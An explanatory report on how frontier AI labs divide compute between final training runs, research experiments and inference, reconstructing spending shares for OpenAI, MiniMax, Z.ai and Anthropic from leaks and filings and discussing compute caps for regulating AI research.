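# How frontier AI labs divide compute among final training runs, research experiments and inference

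## What an AI lab uses its computing power for

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their computing power, or "compute", comes from hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running day and night in data centres. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing resources, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Labs use the chips to train the models they sell, to do research and to run finished models, but they seldom publish how much compute goes to each.

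Final training runs, which produce named products, come at the end of a long and expensive search. Epoch AI estimates that they took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on compute for development in 2024. Public discussion tends to divide a lab's computing into training and inference (running a finished model). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object that the training category hides most of what goes on in development.

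### One model, from idea to product

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text included more worked mathematics. The researcher can test this at low cost by training several small models on different mixtures of text and comparing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats researchers and compute as inputs that are worth little without each other, since researchers contribute ideas and code, and compute makes it possible to try them. Most of these tests are routine. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language-model projects consume, lists hyperparameter searches (trying out settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error), data-mixture experiments like the one above, ablations (retraining with one ingredient removed to see whether it mattered) and failed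 runs.

A data mixture that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team repeats the test at increasing sizes. Before the full-size run, it does trial runs, known in the industry as "derisking runs", to expose problems early. The team may also find that too few worked math solutions exist, in which case it can have an older model write millions more and keep the correct ones. Producing this synthetic data uses inference, because no model is being trained.

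The full-size run then begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors. In post-training, the lab usually trains the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then applies reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Along the way, and especially before release, staff run the model on test questions to measure its abilities and look for dangerous behaviour.

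Once the model is on sale, every customer request takes a little inference. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts inference at roughly half of the company's compute in 2025. The lab's own staff use the model too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, mostly through agents that write and debug code. Much of that code is for the next round of small tests.

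The order is less strict in practice. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a case study of the speech model Moshi, found that most of the compute for ablations and safety analyses was used after the final model was complete.

Four uses cover all of these steps:

| Use | Definition | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The pre-training and post-training that directly produced a model as released | The full-size run, reinforcement learning included |
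| Experiments | All other training for research | Small tests, trial runs, failed runs, models the lab never releases |
| Internal inference | Running trained models inside the lab | Synthetic data, evaluation, staff's coding agents |
| Customer inference | Running trained models for outside users, paying or not | Answering requests |

Development compute is all of a lab's compute except what it uses for customer inference. Epoch AI calls this research and development (R&D) compute. The final-run share is the percentage of development compute that goes to final training runs, with both measured over the same period.

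### Where the lines blur

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify in this scheme. The chips do inference while the model produces its attempts, called rollouts, but the output is used for training rather than served to customers. Rollouts can therefore be counted as internal inference, based on what the chips are doing, or as part of the final training run, based on their purpose. Denain and Wu classify by purpose and count all post-training in the final run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development, count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents.

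Counting rollouts as part of the final training run can substantially increase that run's share of compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 chip-hours for development, including 10 to pre-train its released model and 10 for that model's reinforcement learning, of which rollouts take 8. The final run's share is 20% with rollouts and 12% without them. Including them seems the better convention, because the run could not have produced the model without them. However, this convention classifies similar work differently depending on when it happens. If a model writes a million solutions during its own training, that compute belongs to the final run, but if the lab has a model write the same solutions, stores them and trains on them a month later, it counts as synthetic data generation and therefore as internal inference.

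The other hard case is a large run whose model never reaches the public. The lab may find the result disappointing, judge it too expensive to serve or too dangerous to sell, or keep it for its own staff. Such a run uses chips in the same way as a final training run, but Epoch AI defines the final run as the one that produced the released version, so it counts unreleased models as research compute. This is partly for a practical reason, as outsiders can estimate the training compute of models they know about but have little information about the others. The label therefore depends on a business decision that may come long after training ends. If the lab later releases the model, a large amount of compute moves from experiments to final training runs, even though the run itself hasn't changed.

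The categories also overlap in smaller ways. A conversation with a customer may later become training data, and Dean and Larsen propose that labs report that part of customer inference separately. An agent doing internal inference may start a training job, which is an experiment. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the related problem of separating work that makes models more capable from everything else a lab does. They conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact classification, and settle for a convention that reasonable experts could mostly agree on and that errs towards counting doubtful work as capabilities work.

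### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

Company accounts record compute in dollars. A data centre's logs record it in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip in service for one hour. Laws count FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on a chip. Denain and Wu convert between the three with one formula:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

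Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak a workload achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

If two jobs each rent 1,000 chips for 100 hours at $2 per chip-hour, each uses 100,000 chip-hours and costs $200,000. Suppose the chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, Denain and Wu's figure for Nvidia's H800, the version of its H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The first job performs about 1.2 × 10²³ operations at 35% utilization, and the second performs about 3.6 × 10²² at 10%. The first job therefore performs 3.5 times as many operations as the second and accounts for 78% of the total FLOP but only half the spending.

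Both utilization figures are realistic. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, they assume 5% to 20% in the body of their analysis and 1% to 10% in its appendix. They also expect experiments to have lower utilization than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. OpenAI's 10% is a share of spending, so it could understate final runs' share of operations. If final runs reached 35% utilization and all other development work 10%, then 10% of spending would correspond to 28% of operations. But a final run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning could also have low utilization, and its share of operations might then be no higher than its share of spending.

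Spending can also be a poor guide to chip-hours, because prices vary. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so one budget could buy twice as many hours as another of the same size. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) describes how Anthropic divided an $8.9 billion half-year compute bill between research and serving customers. Those shares of spending equal shares of chip-hours only if Anthropic paid the same hourly price for both.

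Idle chips are a further complication. A lab that rents a cluster and leaves a tenth of it unused still pays for that tenth, so the lab will charge that cost to some activity in its accounts. A log of chip-hours can list the unused tenth on its own line, as Dean and Larsen recommend for spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in service. A count of FLOP leaves it out, because idle chips perform no operations.

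Labs own or rent several kinds of chip at once, so chip-hours must also be adjusted for differences in chip speed. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit measures peak speed, two fleets with the same total may do different amounts of work. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for it than Epoch AI normally does in its database.

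### Why the split matters for regulation

Several laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of FLOP to train. A rule that counts the compute of one run covers at most one of the four uses of compute. A lab could double its experiments or give every researcher ten more agents without changing the number the rule counts. This is a minor defect if the aim is to identify powerful models for testing before release, since the size of the final run roughly indicates what a model can do. It is a serious defect if the aim is to slow or supervise AI research, because most development spending goes to work other than final training runs.

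In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown in research. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three quantities to track in public. Anthropic said it chose compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company included its own allocation for one week in July, divided into categories that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) lists as safety work and AI-driven research. These categories cut across the four uses of compute, so the figures don't show what share went to final training runs.

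Proposals of this kind use two instruments, compute thresholds and compute caps. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer has a legal duty, such as testing the model or notifying a regulator. The developer may exceed the threshold as long as it meets that duty. A compute cap is an amount the developer may not exceed.

A compute cap can apply to a single run or to all the compute a developer uses in a year. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a lab with one million H100s at 35% utilization could still do more than a hundred runs just under the limit each year, since those chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI similarly notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. A yearly cap on development compute would cover all of those runs and the small tests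 as well, but the regulator would need far more information, including an account of everything the lab's chips did. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on such accounts, because a lab could otherwise move the forbidden work to chips that nobody monitors.

Some recent proposals limit the share of compute used for AI R&D instead of the amount. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines an "AI R&D compute cap" as a ceiling on the percentage of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. The amount allowed under such a cap grows with the company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so a fixed percentage would have allowed about four times as much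 research compute at the end of that year as at the start.

Restricting one kind of run also frees its chips for other work. In August 2026, OpenAI limited where staff could run Astra, a new model, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers switching to work that the new controls did not cover. The evidence comes from one week at one company, and the limit was a security measure, not a law.

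## Reconstructing OpenAI's spending from leaked accounts

By one estimate, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. This estimate divides the cost of the final runs by total spending on development compute. The total comes from financial documents that journalists saw. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs, mainly from the number of chips, the length of the largest run and the price of renting a chip.

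### What OpenAI spent on development

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors documents that included its expected costs for the year, and The Information and The New York Times reported the figures. The expected costs were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion is probably one year's share of a larger sum. Epoch AI counts $2 billion, assuming two equal yearly shares. It chose two years for simplicity and acknowledges that the item's meaning is unclear. Companies usually amortize chips they have bought, and OpenAI owned very few in 2024.

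On that assumption, OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute ($3 billion plus $2 billion), and another $1.8 billion for inference brings the total to $6.8 billion. Epoch AI combines training and research because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them. Since OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, these cloud bills should cover nearly all the compute it used.

### What the final runs cost

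To match spending with models, Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to the end of March 2025. This window starts a quarter later than the spending period because a lab pays for training some months before it releases the model. The main models in the window were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video generator Sora Turbo and a preview of the reasoning model o3.

GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and the duration of this run than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost directly:

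cost in dollars = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |
| Resulting cost | $130 million | $1.19 billion | $390 million |

The chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. The duration is based on a run that probably lasted from May to September 2024. The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high estimates, a sensible middle value when an estimate could be too high or too low by some factor.

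The costs in the low and high columns are extreme because they require all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges, which is unlikely when each has a 10% chance of falling below its low value and a 10% chance of exceeding its high one. If the inputs vary independently and follow log-normal distributions (the shape that Denain and Wu assume for chip prices), the middle 80% of outcomes runs from roughly $200 million to $750 million. Epoch AI's later figures fall in this range. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but a note to the article suggests a figure slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost to train.

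For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars with the formula that Denain and Wu also use. It estimated that GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 at 35% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run at the midpoint would take about 18 million chip-hours and cost about $36 million at $2 an hour.

Some of the remaining ranges are very wide. Sora Turbo could have taken from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or $1.6 million to $160 million on the same assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the models they presumably started from, and that updates to GPT-4o took between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's compute. With every range at its midpoint, all the models other than GPT-4.5 together cost only about $60 million.

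Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs. Denain and Wu give a more exact figure of $480 million, or 9.6% of $5 billion. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of that amount, so the estimate for the company's whole year depends largely on one training run.

### How far the share could move

The total for development depends on the amortization period. The table shows this effect and the effect of raising the cost of the final runs to $1 billion, about twice the central estimate.

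| Research compute amortized over | Development compute | Share if final runs cost $480 million | Share if final runs cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12% | 25% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 10% | 20% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 8% | 17% |

The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending is much firmer. Final runs would have had to cost at least $2 billion to make up half, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is only $1.19 billion with all its inputs at the high end.

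The final-run share depends more on how models are matched to spending than on the accounting. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's 2024 spending with models released in a 12-month window that began one quarter later, so it included GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Counting only models released in 2024 would have excluded GPT-4.5 and lowered the share to below 2%. The shift is reasonable for GPT-4.5, because its final run probably took place entirely within 2024. It suits GPT-4o less well, since OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and may have paid for much of its training in 2023, but removing GPT-4o lowers the share by less than one percentage point. A larger problem is that a lab may do one very big run every year or two, which would make its final-run share vary sharply from year to year even if its researchers worked the same way throughout.

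The estimate may also be off because it mixes two sets of prices. Epoch AI priced the final runs at market rental rates, while the $5 billion reflects whatever Microsoft charged OpenAI. According to a TechCrunch report that The Decoder cites, Microsoft credits covered much of OpenAI's training cost, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. If OpenAI paid less than the market rate per chip-hour, the estimate overstates the final runs' share, which was actually below 10%.

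### Checking the totals against later leaks

Two later leaks offer a partial check on the documents from September 2024. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published by the journalist Ed Zitron in late 2025, gives OpenAI's quarterly spending on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but no training costs. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published in June 2026, gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times verified.

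The audited accounts list $7.81 billion in research and development spending for 2024. This includes staff and other costs as well as compute, and is large enough to be consistent with Epoch AI's $5 billion figure. The total doesn't resolve the amortization question, because annual accounts would normally include only that year's share of a cost, however many years it was spread over.

Published figures for OpenAI's inference spending differ by a factor of two. The Information's July 2024 estimate, which Willison (2024) quotes, came from a person who knew about the servers OpenAI rented. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* draws on leaked projections for 2024 and rounds inference spending to $2 billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites another figure from The Information, which includes hosting.

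| Basis | Amount for 2024 |
|---|---|
| The Information's estimate, July 2024 | $4 billion |
| Leaked projections | $1.8 billion to $2 billion |
| Inference and hosting, from The Information | $2.4 billion |
| Azure records | $3.77 billion |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | $2.65 billion |

Some of these figures may be compatible. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its products, and OpenAI's may include the share of revenue it owes Microsoft, which TheWrap puts at $700 million. Subtracting that from the cost of revenue leaves $1.95 billion, close to the projections. The Azure figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It may include inference for free users that OpenAI's accounts list under another heading, or internal inference, which would belong under research and development.

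The accuracy of the Azure records has also been questioned. A Microsoft spokesperson told the Financial Times that "the numbers aren't quite right", according to *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*. Zitron used Microsoft's 20% revenue share to infer that OpenAI had earned at least $2.47 billion in 2024, and doubted the higher figures in the press. The audited accounts later showed revenue of $3.7 billion, as the press had reported, and the blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* criticizes Zitron for not addressing the contradiction. The leaked payments were probably net of money that Microsoft sent back to OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. That would explain Zitron's low estimate without casting doubt on the inference costs, which he did not derive from the revenue share.

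If the whole Azure amount went to serving customers, development took about 57% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 instead of the 74% that the investor documents imply. The share of development compute spent on final runs would stay the same, because development compute doesn't include customer inference. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot, but this doesn't affect the final-run share either. Epoch AI thinks this use was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference.

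The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the Azure records help to estimate how much this matters. By Zitron's figures, 39% of the year's inference spending fell in that quarter. If development spending rose as steeply, about $2 billion of the $5 billion was still a forecast when OpenAI wrote the documents. If that forecast was off by 20%, the final-run share would be between about 9% and 10%.

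### What the other 90% contains

Subtracting the cost of the final runs from spending on development compute leaves about $4.5 billion. This covers both experiments and internal inference, and none of the leaked documents breaks it down further.

Epoch AI nevertheless summarised its finding under the title "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". That is true only if internal inference was fairly small. If internal inference took more than about $1.1 billion, experiments took less than $3.4 billion, or half of the $6.8 billion total, even counting unreleased models as experiments. Denain and Wu's more cautious claim that most development spending went to something other than final runs does not depend on this assumption.

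The remainder also doesn't measure fundamental research, meaning speculative work that may take years to produce results or may never produce any. It includes compute used by a team testing twenty data mixtures for next season's product, as well as by a team trying to replace the standard design of language models. A lab could use 90% of its development compute outside final runs and do almost no fundamental research. The estimate is good evidence that working out how to build a model costs far more than the final training run, but it is poor evidence of how speculative that work is.

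The remainder also depends on what OpenAI chose to release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had not released the model, the run would have counted as an experiment, and the final-run share for 2024 would have been below 2%. Some of the unreleased work in the remainder may also have contributed to later products, and outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI abandoned.

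### GPT-5 and the budget for 2025

Earlier generations of GPT each took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the drop to new methods for training reasoning models, which made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

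Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training, which cuts the cost of the final run about ninefold. The exact factor is uncertain because it comes from limited data and varies with the performance test.

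The new post-training methods explain why OpenAI could manage with a smaller training run for GPT-5, but not why it didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI argues that scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and that both the experiments and the training are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, notably Anthropic in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This explanation is an inference from outside the company, but it fits the timing. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, and GPT-6 to need more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

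OpenAI's development budget grew even though the final training run shrank. Epoch AI used The Information's projections to estimate that OpenAI's spending on development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Spending would still have increased if the 2024 research compute were amortized over four years, which would raise that year's total to $7 billion. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The budget figures support this only indirectly, because they cover the whole company. Sevilla and colleagues point out that research can't be cleanly assigned to one model, since work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 helped GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help its successors.

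Actual spending in 2025 was probably higher than these projections. Sevilla and colleagues put development compute at $8.3 billion and inference at about $8.8 billion, in line with Epoch AI's judgement that the two were roughly equal that year. But the audited accounts, which became public later, show that OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for research and development. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models.

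A rough subtraction of other costs from research and development spending also gives a higher figure, about $13 billion for compute. The accounts list $19.18 billion in research and development costs, which matches the figure of about $19 billion that Stan (2026) cites from the Financial Times in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about $6 billion of OpenAI's research costs went to staff, data and offices. If they underestimated pay, the $13 billion figure is too high.

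Together, the two leaks also hint at OpenAI's spending on internal inference. Zitron's Azure records show $8.67 billion of inference in the first nine months of 2025. Yet the audited accounts for the full year show only $6.05 billion of payments to Microsoft under cost of revenue, and less than $0.6 billion under marketing and administration combined. If both leaks are accurate and count the same payments, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2 billion of Azure inference as research and development. Some or all of that could be internal inference. It could also be inference for free users that OpenAI classified as research, or the Azure figures could be wrong, as Microsoft suggested.

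Nobody has published an estimate of what OpenAI's final runs cost in 2025. If they had again cost $480 million, they would have made up between 4% and 6% of development compute spending, depending on whether that total was closer to $13 billion or $8.3 billion. The true cost could be well above $480 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning-style post-training tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of any final run.

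### Spending plans for 2026 and beyond

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI describes this as roughly triple the 2025 budget, and it is about seven times the 2024 total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports a matching long-run trend, with OpenAI's compute spending growing about threefold a year. The final amount for 2026 may differ from the plan. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. But cash burn is the excess of all spending over all income, so it can't show how much of the increase went to compute.

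The only later split to have leaked is a forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's internal documents forecast $665 billion in spending on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. Training would take about two-thirds of the total, compared with roughly half in 2025. "Training" in such documents probably covers much more than final runs, as it evidently did in 2024, when OpenAI budgeted $3 billion for it and the final runs cost perhaps $480 million.

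These long-range totals have also changed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July.

No reported figure for 2025 or later separates OpenAI's final training runs from its experiments and internal inference. The 10% estimate for 2024 is still the only one of its kind for the company, although Denain and Wu have applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their development spending when they went public.

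## What stock-market filings disclose: MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that sets out its finances and risks. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published theirs before joining the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic filed one in the United States that October. These documents are more reliable than leaks because investors can sue a company that misleads them. They can disclose spending on development compute directly, but outsiders still have to estimate the cost of the final training runs.

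### Estimating the final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax makes language models and a video generator called Hailuo, and Z.ai develops the GLM family of language models. Using the two companies' prospectuses, Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and that Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024, more than 20 times either amount.

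Denain and Wu compared this spending with models released one quarter later, as Epoch AI had done for OpenAI. They therefore counted the final runs for MiniMax's 2025 models and for the models Z.ai released from October 2024 to September 2025. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how many FLOP each model took to train. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP to dollars with the formula they also use for OpenAI. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

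The price of a chip-hour and the utilization are uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. For each draw, they picked a price and a utilization at random from plausible ranges, along with a FLOP figure for any model whose developer disclosed too little to calculate one, and then added up the cost of all the final runs. The simulation gives a final-run share of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, which implies that their final runs cost about $32 million and $27 million, respectively.

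Within a draw, every model gets the same price and utilization, because Denain and Wu regard these as conditions of the market or the period. Errors in them therefore don't cancel out across models. The price affects the results particularly directly, because it changes the estimated cost of the final runs but not the development spending, which comes from the company's accounts. If MiniMax paid $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of the range, instead of the midpoint of $2.12, the final runs' share of its development spending would fall from 22.6% to 16%.

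The estimated shares also depend on the utilization assumed for reinforcement learning. The range in the body of the analysis has a geometric midpoint of 10%, but the one in the appendix has a midpoint of about 3%, which makes the same reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. The published shares probably use the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation. If reinforcement learning made up 30% of Z.ai's final-run costs under that range, switching to the higher range would lower the company's final-run share from 12.3% to about 10%.

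### How far the two shares could move

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated that the run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models most important to their business. They estimate that the run used about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies.

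Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but left its experiments in the development total. If Hailuo's experiments and final runs made up the same share of development compute as Hailuo did of revenue, the total for MiniMax's other models would be about $95 million instead of $141 million, and their final-run share would be 18%.

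With Hailuo 02 included again, the company-wide share for final runs is roughly 16% at the low end of that model's range and roughly 48%, just under half, at the high end.

The development totals are also in some doubt. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of spending at AI companies, which cites pages in the prospectuses, lists $142 million of development compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those three quarters and the last quarter of 2024. The two figures can't both be right unless they measure different things. If the $142 million is correct and the last quarter of 2024 cost as much as an average later quarter, MiniMax spent about $189 million over the four quarters and its final-run share was 17%.

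The figures for Z.ai conflict less directly. Epoch AI's breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. Denain and Wu's total would then leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Spending may have grown that fast, but if Z.ai spent even half as much in the earlier half-year as in the later one, the share falls to about 10%. The disclosed figure also covers only fees paid to outside providers, so it leaves out the servers Z.ai owns or leases.

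All three corrections would lower the final-run shares, so the finding that most development compute is used outside final runs is more reliable than either percentage.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If a frontier lab spends most of its development compute finding out what works, a competitor that learns what works could build a similar model with much less compute. Denain and Wu call this catch-up growth. They predict from it that companies behind the frontier will run fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their development compute on final training runs.

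They describe several ways for a follower to learn. It can read published research, pick up rumours, or study how a rival's model behaves to work out how the rival built it. Just knowing that something is possible can save a long search. A follower can also train its own model on a frontier model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation reduces both the inference a lab needs for synthetic data and the number of experiments it needs to run.

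MiniMax's 22.6% is more than twice OpenAI's 9.6%, which seems to fit the prediction, but the share is that high because of a video model, Hailuo. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Claude is a language model, so copying its answers would do little to reduce the experiments needed for Hailuo. Copying would help with MiniMax's language models, but the share for those could be as low as 12%.

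Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern, because its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's even though it was also behind the frontier. Denain and Wu mention a test in which its model GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model can learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

The comparison with OpenAI depends heavily on one large training run, GPT-4.5. If that run had fallen outside the period, OpenAI's share would have been below 2%, and both Chinese companies would have comfortably fitted the prediction.

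The final-run share can also differ for reasons unrelated to learning from rivals. A company that releases every large model it trains will have a higher share than one that runs the same experiments but keeps half its large models private. A small budget may also matter. *The finances of AI*, an Epoch AI overview, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, so these firms may be unable to afford a broad research programme. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, each with wide error bars, provide no strong evidence for or against the hypothesis. A better test would follow one company for several years as it approached or fell behind the frontier.

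### Anthropic's compute bill

The best split of Anthropic's compute for 2025 comes from the press. In December 2025, The Information reported the company's "optimistic" projections for the year: $4.5 billion in revenue, $4.1 billion spent on training models and a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, so these projections imply delivery costs of $2.7 billion, or 60% of revenue. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion as development compute and the $2.7 billion as inference for customers. On this estimate, development took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending.

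Epoch AI describes its Anthropic estimates as somewhat speculative. Delivery costs may include items other than compute, such as customer support, in which case inference cost less than $2.7 billion. "Training" may exclude the cost of some models that staff ran for their own work, in which case development cost more than $4.1 billion. Either error would make the estimated development share too low.

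Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the American form of a prospectus, followed on October 26, 2026. It is preliminary and may still change, and Anthropic amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.863 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half.

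Downing reports that most of the first-half bill went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. On that estimate, customer inference cost less than $3 billion. If all the rest went to research and development, that work cost about $6 billion or more. But some of the rest may belong under other headings, and "most" means only more than half the bill, or more than about $4.5 billion.

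The filing can also be used to check the press figures for 2025. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, while Epoch AI's estimates for the full year add up to $6.8 billion. Both can be correct if the last quarter cost about $2.4 billion, which is plausible because the average was about $1.5 billion a quarter before it and $4.5 billion a quarter in the following half-year. The total for 2025 therefore looks sound, but this comparison does not confirm how Epoch AI divided it.

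The two splits suggest that spending on development grew faster than spending on customer inference. Development rose from an average of about $340 million a month in 2025 to perhaps $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026, while customer inference rose from about $225 million to less than $500 million. Part of this shift may come from the change of source, because the press figures and the filing may separate development from customer inference differently.

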